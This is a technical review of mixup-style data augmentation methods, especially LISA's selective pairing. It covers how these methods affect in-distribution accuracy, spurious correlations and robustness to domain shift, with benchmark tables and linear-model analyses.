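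On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the test error of a small residual network from 5.6% to 4.2%, and on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, it improved a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points when training lasted 90 epochs and by 1.5 points when it lasted 200. Small models can lose accuracy with mixup. On spoken commands, the error of a small network rose from 10.3% to 11.3% with $\alpha=0.2$, while that of a larger one fell from 4.6% to 3.4%.

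Mixup's in-distribution gain seems to require pairs from different classes. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 4.2% error with unrestricted pairs, but 5.2%, no better than well-tuned ERM, when they mixed only images of the same class. LISA also uses same-class pairs, but takes them from different domains.

### Why mixup helps in-distribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup makes a model's output change steadily from one training example to another. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without mixup on blends of two training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input.

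Mixup is also a regulariser because it makes the training data harder to memorise. In one experiment, half the CIFAR-10 training labels were random. By the end of training, ERM had learned nearly all the wrong labels and had a test error of 44.6%, while Mixup with $\alpha=32$ had left 86% of the wrong labels unlearned and had a test error of 12.7%.

A model that does well on mixup's blended examples does not necessarily do well on the original ones. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but proves that mixup does minimise it under mild conditions on the data.

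### Label noise and long training

The mixed label can be wrong for the mixed input. Suppose the correct output for an input $x$ is $x^2$, and mixup blends the inputs 0 and 2 in equal parts. The blended input is 1, whose correct output is 1, but mixup assigns it the label 2, the average of 0 and 4. In classification, a blend of examples from two classes can resemble a third class, which is called manifold intrusion.

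Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, analyse how this noise affects a linear regression on fixed features. If $\theta^*$ is the correct weight and $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ is the error that the noisy labels cause in the final solution, gradient descent with a single weight gives

$$\theta_t-\theta^*=(\theta_0-\theta^*)e^{-kt}+\theta^{\text{noise}}(1-e^{-kt}),$$

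where $k$ sets the speed of learning. With a correct weight of 1, a noise term of 0.2, a start at 0 and $k=1$, the weight rises to the correct value at about $t=1.8$. It then overshoots and settles at 1.2. Training for longer makes the model worse, even though the mixup loss keeps falling.

Real networks showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with mixup began to fall after about 200 epochs and was still falling late in a run of 1,600. Accuracy did not decline this way with ERM. With random crops and flips, and only a tenth of the data, the decline came much later. These tests were all in-distribution, and the regression model explains them only by analogy.

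RegMixup, a later variant, keeps the ordinary loss on unmixed examples and adds the mixup loss as a second term:

$$\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\eta\,\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y).$$

The weight $\eta$ controls the strength of the mixup term. The model therefore always trains on some examples whose labels mixing has not changed.

### Mixing hidden features

Manifold mixup, which Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Manifold Mixup*, blends a network's internal activations. Each training step works as follows:

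1. Choose a random layer $k$ from a set that may include the input.
2. Run two batches through the network up to that layer, which gives the activations $g_k(x)$ and $g_k(x')$.
3. Mix the activations and the labels with the same ratio $\lambda$.
4. Run the mixed activations through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss against the mixed labels and update all the weights, including those before layer $k$.

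In practice, the second batch is just the first in a different order.

Text needs mixup of hidden features because words are discrete. A language model represents each word or word fragment by an arbitrary number, so averaging 1,000 and 3,000 gives 2,000, which may stand for something unrelated. But the model first turns these numbers into vectors, which can be averaged. A common choice is to mix the single vector that summarises each text, which also avoids aligning texts of different lengths.

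Hidden-feature mixing lets the network adjust what it mixes. Suppose a point in a hidden layer lies halfway between a cat and a dog, but also near the cat end of the line between another pair. Mixup then assigns two different labels to the same point. Training can move the hidden representations of the original images until the labels agree, but it can't change the pixels.

Verma and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network with a large enough hidden layer, this removes the conflict completely. If the layer has $h$ dimensions and the data has $d$ classes, the representations of each class lie in a flat subspace of $h-d+1$ dimensions. With two classes and a two-dimensional layer, each class collapses onto a line. They also measured how much each class varied outside its main direction in networks trained on handwritten digits. The total was 79 without mixup, 67 with input mixup and 41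 with manifold mixup.

With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, test error was 4.8% without mixup, 3.8% with input mixup and 3.0% with manifold mixup. Zhang and colleagues had found no advantage in mixing hidden features. Their error was 4.2% when they mixed inputs, 4.4% when they mixed at an early layer and 6.0% when they mixed at a late one. The results may differ because they mixed at the same layer throughout a run, whereas manifold mixup draws a new layer for each batch.

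### CutMix and MixStyle

CutMix pastes a rectangular piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If the pasted piece covers 30% of the image, its class gets 30% of the label. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) argue in *InstructMixup* that random pairing can cover the part of the image that matters. Their method edits and recombines patches within a single image, so the label stays the same.

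MixStyle was designed for domain generalisation and mixes only the statistics of the hidden features. In a convolutional network, each channel of a layer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ over the positions in the image. These often reflect style, such as contrast or colour, more than content. MixStyle standardises the activations $z$ of one image and then gives them a blend of its own statistics and those of another image, ideally from a different domain:

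$$\big(\lambda\sigma+(1-\lambda)\sigma'\big)\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\mu'.$$

Suppose a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for a photograph, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a sketch. Mixing these statistics with a weight of 0.7 on the photograph gives a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.7. An activation of 6 in the photograph becomes 4.5, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The photograph keeps its label because its content should not have changed. This assumption fails if the channel's mean and standard deviation carry information about the class.

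### DomainBed results

DomainBed's mixup blends inputs from random pairs of domains. The table shows its gain over ERM in percentage points. The first three columns of figures come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz with training-domain validation. The next column uses later results listed in *SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021), and the last uses the original experiment with oracle validation.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Gain | Gain, later results | Gain, oracle |
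|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 69.0 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 39.6 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

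Mixup's effect differed consistently between datasets, which the average does not show. Mixup raised accuracy on OfficeHome by about 1.5 points in every comparison and lowered it on DomainNet by about as much. It also lowered accuracy on PACS each time. The gain on TerraIncognita is less certain, since it almost disappeared with oracle validation.

The standard schedule on DomainNet is too short for over-training to explain the drop in accuracy. Too little training is a more plausible cause, since longer training helped ERM on DomainNet and mixup on ImageNet. The DomainBed experiments do not test this explanation directly, and it does not fit PACS, where mixup raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy in the SWAD experiments.

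Kim and colleagues also mixed features across domains within a class. Their method, SelfReg, adds a penalty that pulls each image's features towards a blend of features from other images of the same class. With a ResNet-18 on PACS, average accuracy was 82.75% without the mixing step and 82.84% with it. This difference is too small to be a clear gain, since the standard deviation over 20 runs was at least 0.6 points.

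### Why mixing does not remove a spurious correlation

Vanilla mixup blends a spurious feature in the same proportion as the label. If a water bird over water gets 70% of the weight and a land bird over land gets 30%, the background is 70% water and the label is 70% water bird, so the background predicts the mixed label as well as the bird does.

A short calculation shows that this is true in general for linear relationships. Let $s$ be a feature, such as colour, and let $y$ be the label. For two examples drawn independently from the training data,

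$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde s,\tilde y)=\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,y).$$

Mixing shrinks the variances of the feature and the label, and their covariance, by the same factor (0.58 for a ratio of 0.7), so their correlation stays the same. This applies to every feature, including the useful ones. Linear regression therefore has the same best weights on the mixed data as on the original data, and relies on colour just as much.

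Neural networks are nonlinear, so mixup can change which features they use, but nothing in the mixing rule favours shape over colour. Mixing hidden features has the same problem once the hidden layer represents the spurious feature. RegMixup only adds a second loss, in which the spurious correlation is also intact.

The results on Colored MNIST are consistent with this argument. In the original experiment, Mixup and ERM differed by at most 0.1 points under both training-domain and oracle validation. Pairing examples across domains does not help when the relation between colour and label is reversed in the test domain, because colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains. MixStyle changes feature statistics without changing the label, so it could weaken such a correlation if those statistics capture colour.

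### Mixup with different pretrained models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained 1,330 models to compare the effects of pretraining and augmentation. They started from seven pretrained networks (three ResNet-50s and four vision transformers). Some were pretrained on labelled images and others on unlabelled ones, using either the standard ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, or a larger version with 14 million.

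They also tested GroupMix, a version of mixup that gives more weight to labels from small groups. A group with $n_j$ training examples gets the weight

$$g_j=\frac{e^{C/\sqrt{n_j}}}{\sum_k e^{C/\sqrt{n_k}}},$$

and the mixed label becomes $g(x_1)\lambda y_1+g(x_2)(1-\lambda)y_2$. The waterbirds training set has 3,498 land birds over land, 1,057 water birds over water, 184 land birds over water and only 56 water birds over land. With $C=10$, for example, the weights would be 0.14, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.45. Mistakes on the rarest group would then cost about three times as much as mistakes on the most common one.

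The table shows scores averaged over the seven pretrained networks. The scores are worst-group accuracy for waterbirds and FMoW, OOD accuracy for Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and macro F1 for iWildCam. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and counts every species equally.

| Dataset | Ordinary augmentation | Mixup | GroupMix | Networks that mixup improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.5 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 4 of 7 |
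| FMoW | 36.6 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 4 of 7 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 4 of 7 |
| iWildCam | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 4 of 7 |
| DomainNet | 45.8 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 1 of 7 |

Mixup again lowered accuracy on DomainNet, this time with almost every pretrained network. On the other datasets, whether it helped depended on the network. On waterbirds, for instance, it improved all three ResNet-50s, by 1.9 to 4.2 points, but only one of the four vision transformers.

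Mixup's fall on Camelyon17 is doubtful. Its scores for the three networks where it fell are identical to CORAL's in the same table, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error. For the other four networks, mixup gained between 0.7 and 2.7 points. In a separate test with the benchmark's default network, it raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.8%, though accuracy with ordinary augmentation had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs.

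The gain on waterbirds does not show that mixup removes spurious correlations, because Liu, Xu and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from each group for every batch, which already breaks the link between bird and background. GroupMix differs from mixup only in its group weights, so its gain of 2.4 points over mixup comes from the weighting. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss and does not require mixing, did better still, at 88.0%.

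Pretraining mattered much more than mixup. With ordinary augmentation, pretraining a vision transformer on the larger labelled ImageNet instead of the smaller one raised its worst-group accuracy on waterbirds from 76.3% to 88.5%. The same change raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on DomainNet from 40.9% to 49.8%.

### Recent comparisons

Recent methods often use mixing as one component. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, train a network on one domain with a written description of the target domain, such as night-time driving in snow. They use CLIP's embedding of the description to shift the features of some images towards the target. They then mix these with the unshifted features of other images, and mix the labels in the same ratio. Unlike vanilla mixup, this moves features towards a chosen domain. The method also trains the network to match CLIP's image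 features, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how much feature mixing contributes.

*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what to mix. It splits an image into waves of different frequencies. The amplitudes, or strengths, of the waves mostly reflect style, while their phases, or positions, carry most of the content. D-GAP mixes the amplitudes of two images from different domains, more strongly at frequencies to which the model is sensitive, and keeps the phases of the first image. It then adds some ordinary pixel blending. The table gives OOD scores for the full method and its parts. Scores are macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls, a set of bird recordings, and accuracy for the other datasets.

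| Dataset | No mixing | Pixels only | Amplitudes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.2 | 29.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.4 | 69.8 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| BirdCalls | 30.1 | 32.4 | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Galaxy10 | 54.3 | 68.2 | 77.9 | 83.4 |

Amplitude mixing helped on all four datasets and always did better than pixel blending, which supports MixStyle's idea of changing the style and leaving the content alone. On Galaxy10, which has galaxy images from two telescopes, the method mixed in unlabelled images from the test telescope, so its large gains there are not evidence about unseen domains. On the other three datasets, both images in each mix came from the training domains.

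Pixel blending in D-GAP differs from mixup because the method's formulas do not mix the labels. On Camelyon17, a tumour patch blended with healthy tissue would keep the label "tumour" even if little of the tumour remained visible. That may be why pixel blending also lowered ID accuracy there, from 92.3% to 87.5%.

Wang and colleagues also included standard mixup and CutMix as baselines. Neither did better than the best earlier method that mixes images in frequency space, which scored 34.7 on iWildCam, 92.2 on Camelyon17, 35.1 on BirdCalls and 74.1 on Galaxy10. Mixup added about 1% to the time of an ordinary training step, while D-GAP made each step almost four times as long.

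## LISA: choosing which examples to mix, tested on nine datasets

Vanilla mixup leaves a spurious correlation intact because it blends the misleading feature and the label in the same proportion. LISA, short for "learning invariant predictors with selective augmentation", restricts which examples it blends so that the feature and the label no longer change together. Yao, Wang and colleagues introduced LISA in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), where it beat ERM on all nine datasets they tried.

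### How LISA chooses pairs

Yao and colleagues illustrate LISA with a version of Colored MNIST in which every digit is green or red. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled "low" and digits 5 to 9 "high". In training, 80% of low digits are green and 80% of high digits are red. The test set reverses this, with 90% of low digits in red. Each colour is a domain in this version. In DomainBed's version, a domain is a set of images with a particular relation between colour and label, so mixing across domains does not separate colour from label.

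LISA has two rules for choosing the partner of each example:

- *Same label, different domain.* The partner of a green 2 is a red low digit, such as a red 4. The blend is partly green and partly red, but its label is still "low".
- *Same domain, different label.* The partner of a green 2 is a green high digit, such as a green 7. With a mixing ratio of 0.7, the label is 70% low and 30% high, but the colour is green at any ratio.

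Under the first rule, each class is on average half green and half red, so colour no longer predicts the label. Under the second, the label changes while the colour stays the same, so the model has to use the shapes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a mixing ratio from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which favours ratios near one half.
2. Choose the same-label rule with probability $p_{\mathrm{sel}}$, and otherwise the same-domain rule.
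3. For each example in the batch, draw a random partner that meets the rule.
4. Mix the inputs and labels as in ordinary mixup, and update the model on the mixed batch.

Yao and colleagues chose $p_{\mathrm{sel}}$ by cross-validation. It was 0.5 on three datasets, where each rule also helped on its own and the same-domain rule did slightly better. It was 1 on the other six, so LISA never used the same-domain rule there.

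LISA mixes images at the pixel level. Yao and colleagues used plain mixup on two image datasets and CutMix on the other five. They mixed hidden features only for the two text datasets. In their comparisons, vanilla mixup used the same type of mixing as LISA on each dataset, so "vanilla mixup" on Camelyon17 means CutMix with random pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which uses LISA as a baseline, also describes a type of mixing that varies with the dataset.

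On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, LISA worked best when it ignored the domain labels. It mixed each example with another of the same label, even if both came from the same domain (in Camelyon17, the same hospital). Here, LISA is therefore just CutMix within each class and needs no domain labels.

### Four datasets with known groups

Yao and colleagues tested subpopulation shift on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CivilComments and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the training set has 22,880 blond women but 1,387 blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight in training, without mixing examples.

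| Dataset | ERM | Vanilla mixup | Upweighting | Vanilla mixup + upweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 56.2 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 46.4 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |

Upweighting alone achieves most of LISA's very large gains over ERM. On waterbirds, it gives 24.3 of LISA's 25.5 points, or about 95%. The share is 90% on Colored MNIST, 86% on CelebA and 80% on CivilComments. LISA's 1.2-point lead over upweighting on waterbirds is only about 1.4 standard errors over three runs, but its lead is clearer on the other three datasets.

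Standard mixup without upweighting lowered worst-group accuracy on waterbirds and CelebA. Adding upweighting raised it by 29 and 42 points, respectively. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a different way of weighting mixed examples, which improved on mixup by 33.8% on waterbirds and 38.9% on CelebA but only 2.9% on CivilComments.

A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognised every digit would score 75%. LISA scores close to that, which leaves almost no room to improve.

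In these four experiments, LISA also drew a batch from every group at each training step, so rare groups appeared as often as common ones. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) later tested how much of the gain comes from this kind of resampling.

LISA raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy, from 97.0% to 91.8% on waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.4% on CelebA and from 92.2% to 89.2% on CivilComments. It is still a standard baseline for spurious correlations, for example in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

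### Five datasets with unseen domains

For domain shift, Yao and colleagues used Camelyon17, FMoW and three datasets not yet described in this report. RxRx1 has microscope images of cells, and the model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The test images come from experimental batches absent from training. For Amazon, the model predicts star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. MetaShift has photographs of cats and dogs against new backgrounds.

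The table gives scores in percent with standard deviations, over ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for the others. The scores are average accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, and worst-group accuracy for FMoW and MetaShift. For Amazon, the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. "In-group mixup" pairs examples with the same label and the same domain.

| Dataset | ERM | Vanilla mixup | In-group mixup | LISA | LISA's gain over ERM |
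|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 | 75.5 ± 6.7 | 77.1 ± 6.5 | +6.8 |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.7 | +3.2 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 24.4 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 0.8 | +2.0 |
| Amazon | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.8 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 0.0 | +0.9 |
| MetaShift | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 54.2 ± 0.7 | +2.1 |

These gains are much smaller than those under subpopulation shift. The 6.8-point gain on Camelyon17 is the largest but also the noisiest, at about 2.4 standard errors. In-group mixup, which never combines images from different hospitals, gained 5.2 points, and its difference from LISA is well within the noise. The gain on Camelyon17 may therefore come mostly from mixing within a class.

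The Camelyon17 validation images come from a fourth hospital, which is also absent from training. On that hospital, LISA's accuracy was 81.8%, 3.1 points lower than ERM's 84.9%. Yao and colleagues cite the smaller gap between validation and test accuracy as a sign of robustness, but the gap shrank partly because validation accuracy fell. Averaged over the two unseen hospitals, LISA's gain over ERM is about 1.9 points.

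RxRx1 is the only one of the five for which Yao and colleagues report accuracy on new data from the training domains. LISA raised this ID accuracy by 5.3 points, from 35.9% to 41.2%, but raised OOD accuracy by only 2.0 points. A probit line of slope one through the ERM result predicts about 35% OOD accuracy at LISA's ID accuracy, three points more than LISA achieved. LISA improved accuracy on RxRx1 but showed no sign of effective robustness.

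LISA's gain on Amazon is tiny in practice. The validation set has 75 reviews per reviewer, and if the test set does too, scores of 53.3% and 54.7% correspond to 40 and 41 correct reviews. ERM's result is consistent with one run at 54.7% and two at 53.3%. LISA scored 54.7% in all three runs, but its average accuracy over all reviews was 70.8%, compared with 71.9% for ERM.

On FMoW, accuracy rose only in the worst region, and average accuracy was nearly unchanged (52.8% against 53.0%). The Wild-Time benchmark later tested LISA more widely on shifts over time like the one in FMoW.

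### Increasing the distance between training and test

MetaShift includes a measure of the distance between two sets of photographs, based on the objects that appear in them. Yao and colleagues used it to make the task harder in steps. The test images always showed cats and dogs with shelves, and the training cats were always on sofas and beds. Only the backgrounds of the training dogs changed, from cabinets and beds, which were closest to the test images, to surfboards, which were farthest.

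| Distance | ERM | Best other method | LISA | LISA's lead over the best other method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 81.3 | +1.2 |
| 0.71 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 69.7 | +0.8 |
| 1.12 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 54.2 | +1.9 |
| 1.43 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | +3.3 |

Yao and colleagues report that LISA's lead over ERM at the largest distance is 9.6% in relative terms. That is 3.3 percentage points, or about ten images, since the test set has only 306 dogs and 235 cats. The lead tends to grow with distance, but LISA's accuracy still falls by 44 points, compared with 47 for ERM. At the largest distance, both methods misclassify most images of one of the two animals.

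### Do predictions become independent of the domain?

Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's gains to more *invariant* predictions, meaning that the model's outputs for a class depend less on the domain. They measured this in two main ways. The first trains a simple classifier to guess the domain from the model's outputs, where lower accuracy suggests more invariance. The second compares the distribution $P_{y,d}$ of outputs for class $y$ in domain $d$ with the distributions for the same class in other domains. It averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, over all classes and pairs of domains:

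$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y||\mathcal D|^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{d,d'}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{y,d}\,\|\,P_{y,d'}\big).$$

| Dataset | Domain guessed, ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA | Divergence, ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 82.9% | 92.3% | 58.4% | 6.29 | 4.74 | 0.57 |
| Waterbirds | 95.0% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 1.89 | 2.91 | 0.13 |
| Camelyon17 | 49.4% | 52.8% | 45.2% | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
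| MetaShift | 68.0% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

LISA was the most invariant on both measures, even compared with three methods that aim directly at invariance. The first measure is hard to interpret when domain and label are correlated. In the waterbirds training set, the bird's correct label is enough to guess the background correctly for 95% of the images, so even a model that ignored the background could score that high. The divergence avoids this problem because it compares outputs within a class.

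Lower divergence, which indicates greater invariance, did not always bring higher accuracy. On Camelyon17, vanilla mixup nearly matched LISA's divergence but improved on ERM's accuracy by only 0.9 points. IRM had a lower divergence than ERM, 0.88 against 1.54, but its accuracy was six points lower. A model can make its outputs similar across hospitals without making them correct, so invariance may explain some of the accuracy differences on Camelyon17 but cannot explain them all.

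### Why selective pairs can remove a shortcut

The argument for invariance is clearest for a linear model with two features. Suppose a shape feature averages 0 for low digits and 1 for high ones, and a colour feature averages 0 for green and 2 for red. Both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of each class has its usual colour.

Least squares on the original data gives a weight of about 0.17 to shape and 0.12 to colour. This model misclassifies 24% of examples overall but 57% of the green high digits and red low digits. The best weights are the same under vanilla mixup. Under either of LISA's rules, the covariance between colour and label is zero, so the model ignores colour and misclassifies 31% of every group. This cuts the worst-group error by almost half but raises the overall error at the training proportions from 24% to 31%. LISA similarly loses average accuracy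 on waterbirds.

Yao and colleagues prove a more general result for data in which each combination of label $y$ and domain $d$ is a Gaussian cloud:

$$x\mid y,d\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu^{(y,d)},\Sigma\big).$$

There are two labels and two domains, all equally common, and each of the two rare combinations makes up a share $\alpha<1/4$ of the data. The difference between the class means, $\Delta$, is the same in both domains, so a classifier based on it works in both. If one pools the domains, the difference becomes $\tilde\Delta$, which also contains the spurious part. The angle between them determines

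$$\xi=\frac{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tilde\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert},\qquad \lVert v\rVert=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

A low $\xi$ means that the pooled data point in a misleading direction. The theorem shows that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and vanilla mixup if, for some large enough constant $C$,

$$\xi<\min\left(\frac{\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert}\right)-C\alpha,\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\max(\mathrm{Var}\,\lambda,\,1/4)}\ge\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

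The comparison holds up to an error of order $\frac{p\log n}{n}+\frac{p}{\alpha n}$ for $n$ examples with $p$ features, so it needs many examples even of the rare combinations. A second theorem extends the result to an unseen domain if the domain's classes also differ by $\Delta$ and the domain lies in a suitable direction from the training data.

These conditions are restrictive. With ratios from Beta(2, 2), the left side of the second condition is 1.2. If $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ are equally long, their length can be at most about 0.77, and even the best classifier within one domain would be wrong 35% of the time. The first condition excludes the example with shape and colour, because $\xi$ equals $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\lVert\tilde\Delta\rVert$ exactly, and so cannot be smaller, whenever the domain changes only features unrelated to the class difference.

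LISA helps in that example anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem supports the mechanism but is a poor predictor of which datasets will benefit. The theorem also omits upweighting, the most important alternative. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) covers upweighting, downsampling and mixup in a similar Gaussian setting, but only for methods that retrain a network's last layer.

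### Cramér's V as a guide to when LISA helps

If LISA works by removing a spurious correlation, it should do little when there is none. Yao and colleagues tested this by giving every group the same number of training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Balanced data | ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.7 | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| Waterbirds | 88.1 | 88.2 | 87.1 |
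| CelebA | 86.1 | 88.9 | 87.2 |

Vanilla mixup did best on all three datasets, although it beat ERM by less than one point on two of them. LISA was slightly worse than ERM on two datasets. If these are worst-group accuracies, as in the main experiments, ERM trained on balanced data came within about three points of LISA trained on the original data for CelebA, and within about one point for the other two. This again suggests that balancing alone can provide much of LISA's benefit.

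To measure the correlation between domain and label, Yao and colleagues used Cramér's V. Let $k_{y,d}$ be the number of examples with label $y$ in domain $d$, and let $\tilde k_{y,d}$ be the number expected if label and domain were independent. For $N$ examples,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N\min(|\mathcal Y|-1,\,|\mathcal D|-1)}\sum_{y,d}\frac{(k_{y,d}-\tilde k_{y,d})^2}{\tilde k_{y,d}}}.$$

$V$ is 0 if the domain and label are independent, and 1 if they are perfectly associated. With 100 low digits and 100 high ones, 80 of each in their usual colour, the expected count in every group is 50. Each actual count differs from that by 30, so the sum is 4 × 30²/50 = 72, and $V$ is the square root of 72/200, or 0.6.

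| Dataset | Cramér's V | LISA's gain over ERM, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.872 | +16.6 |
| Waterbirds | 0.867 | +25.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.600 | +73.3 |
| MetaShift | 0.493 | +2.1 |
| Amazon | 0.338 | +0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.307 | +41.5 |
| FMoW | 0.111 | +3.2 |
| RxRx1 | 0.007 | +2.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.0004 | +6.8 |

LISA did best without domain labels on the three datasets with the lowest Cramér's V. The measure is useful for deciding whether to use domain labels, because there is little point in pairing across domains to break a correlation that does not exist. It does not predict the size of the gain. CelebA has a lower value than Amazon but gained over 40 points more, and Camelyon17 has the lowest value but the largest gain among the five datasets with unseen domains. The measure also does not show which of the two rules to use. Yao and colleagues recommend the same-domain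 rule for strong correlations, but they did not use it on CivilComments, which has the highest value. Their explanation is that CivilComments has eight domains, while the other subpopulation datasets have two.

One problem is that Cramér's V measures only how strongly the label is associated with the name of the domain. The training hospitals in Camelyon17 have almost the same proportion of tumour patches, so knowing the hospital barely helps to predict the label. A model could still learn to rely on a stain colour that happens to occur with tumours in the training data.

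Cramér's V also doesn't measure how visible the domain is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, trained classifiers to tell apart Camelyon17 patches from different combinations of class and hospital. The error was 18.9% for different classes from the same hospital and 1.5% for the same class from different hospitals. The hospital was therefore much easier to recognise than the tumour, even though Cramér's V was almost zero.

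### A separate test, and features worth keeping

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) ran LISA again on three datasets with unseen domains, using the same-label rule. They compared it with augmentations designed for each dataset, which change only the features they considered misleading. For Camelyon17, they randomly changed the stain colours. For iWildCam, they pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. For BirdCalls, they pasted bird calls into other recordings from the same region. Scores are accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two.

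| Dataset | ID, no augmentation | ID, LISA | OOD, no augmentation | OOD, LISA | OOD, designed augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 65.2 | 73.6 | 90.5 |
| iWildCam | 46.5 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | 70.0 | 69.7 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 37.8 |

LISA's OOD gain on Camelyon17 was still clear over 20 runs, at 8.4 points or about 2.8 standard errors, while ID accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. On BirdCalls, the gain was about one standard error, and on iWildCam LISA scored slightly below ordinary training both ID and OOD.

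Gao and colleagues argue that invariance can discard useful information. Elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests, so the habitat in the background helps identify a blurred animal even at a new camera. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from *any* camera, the OOD score on iWildCam fell from 36.5 to 34.7. The same change on BirdCalls, using recordings from any region, lowered the score from 37.8 to 33.7.

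They also analyse a linear model in which some features that vary between domains, such as habitat, help predict the label. If an augmentation randomises all such features, the expected error on unseen domains exceeds the best achievable error by a fixed amount $K$, however many training domains there are. With ordinary training on $D$ domains, the excess is at least $K(1-D/p)$, where $p$ is the number of features that vary between domains and $D<p$. This lower bound shrinks as domains are added, and the actual error also fell in simulations. Full randomisation did better than ordinary training only when both examples and domains were scarce.

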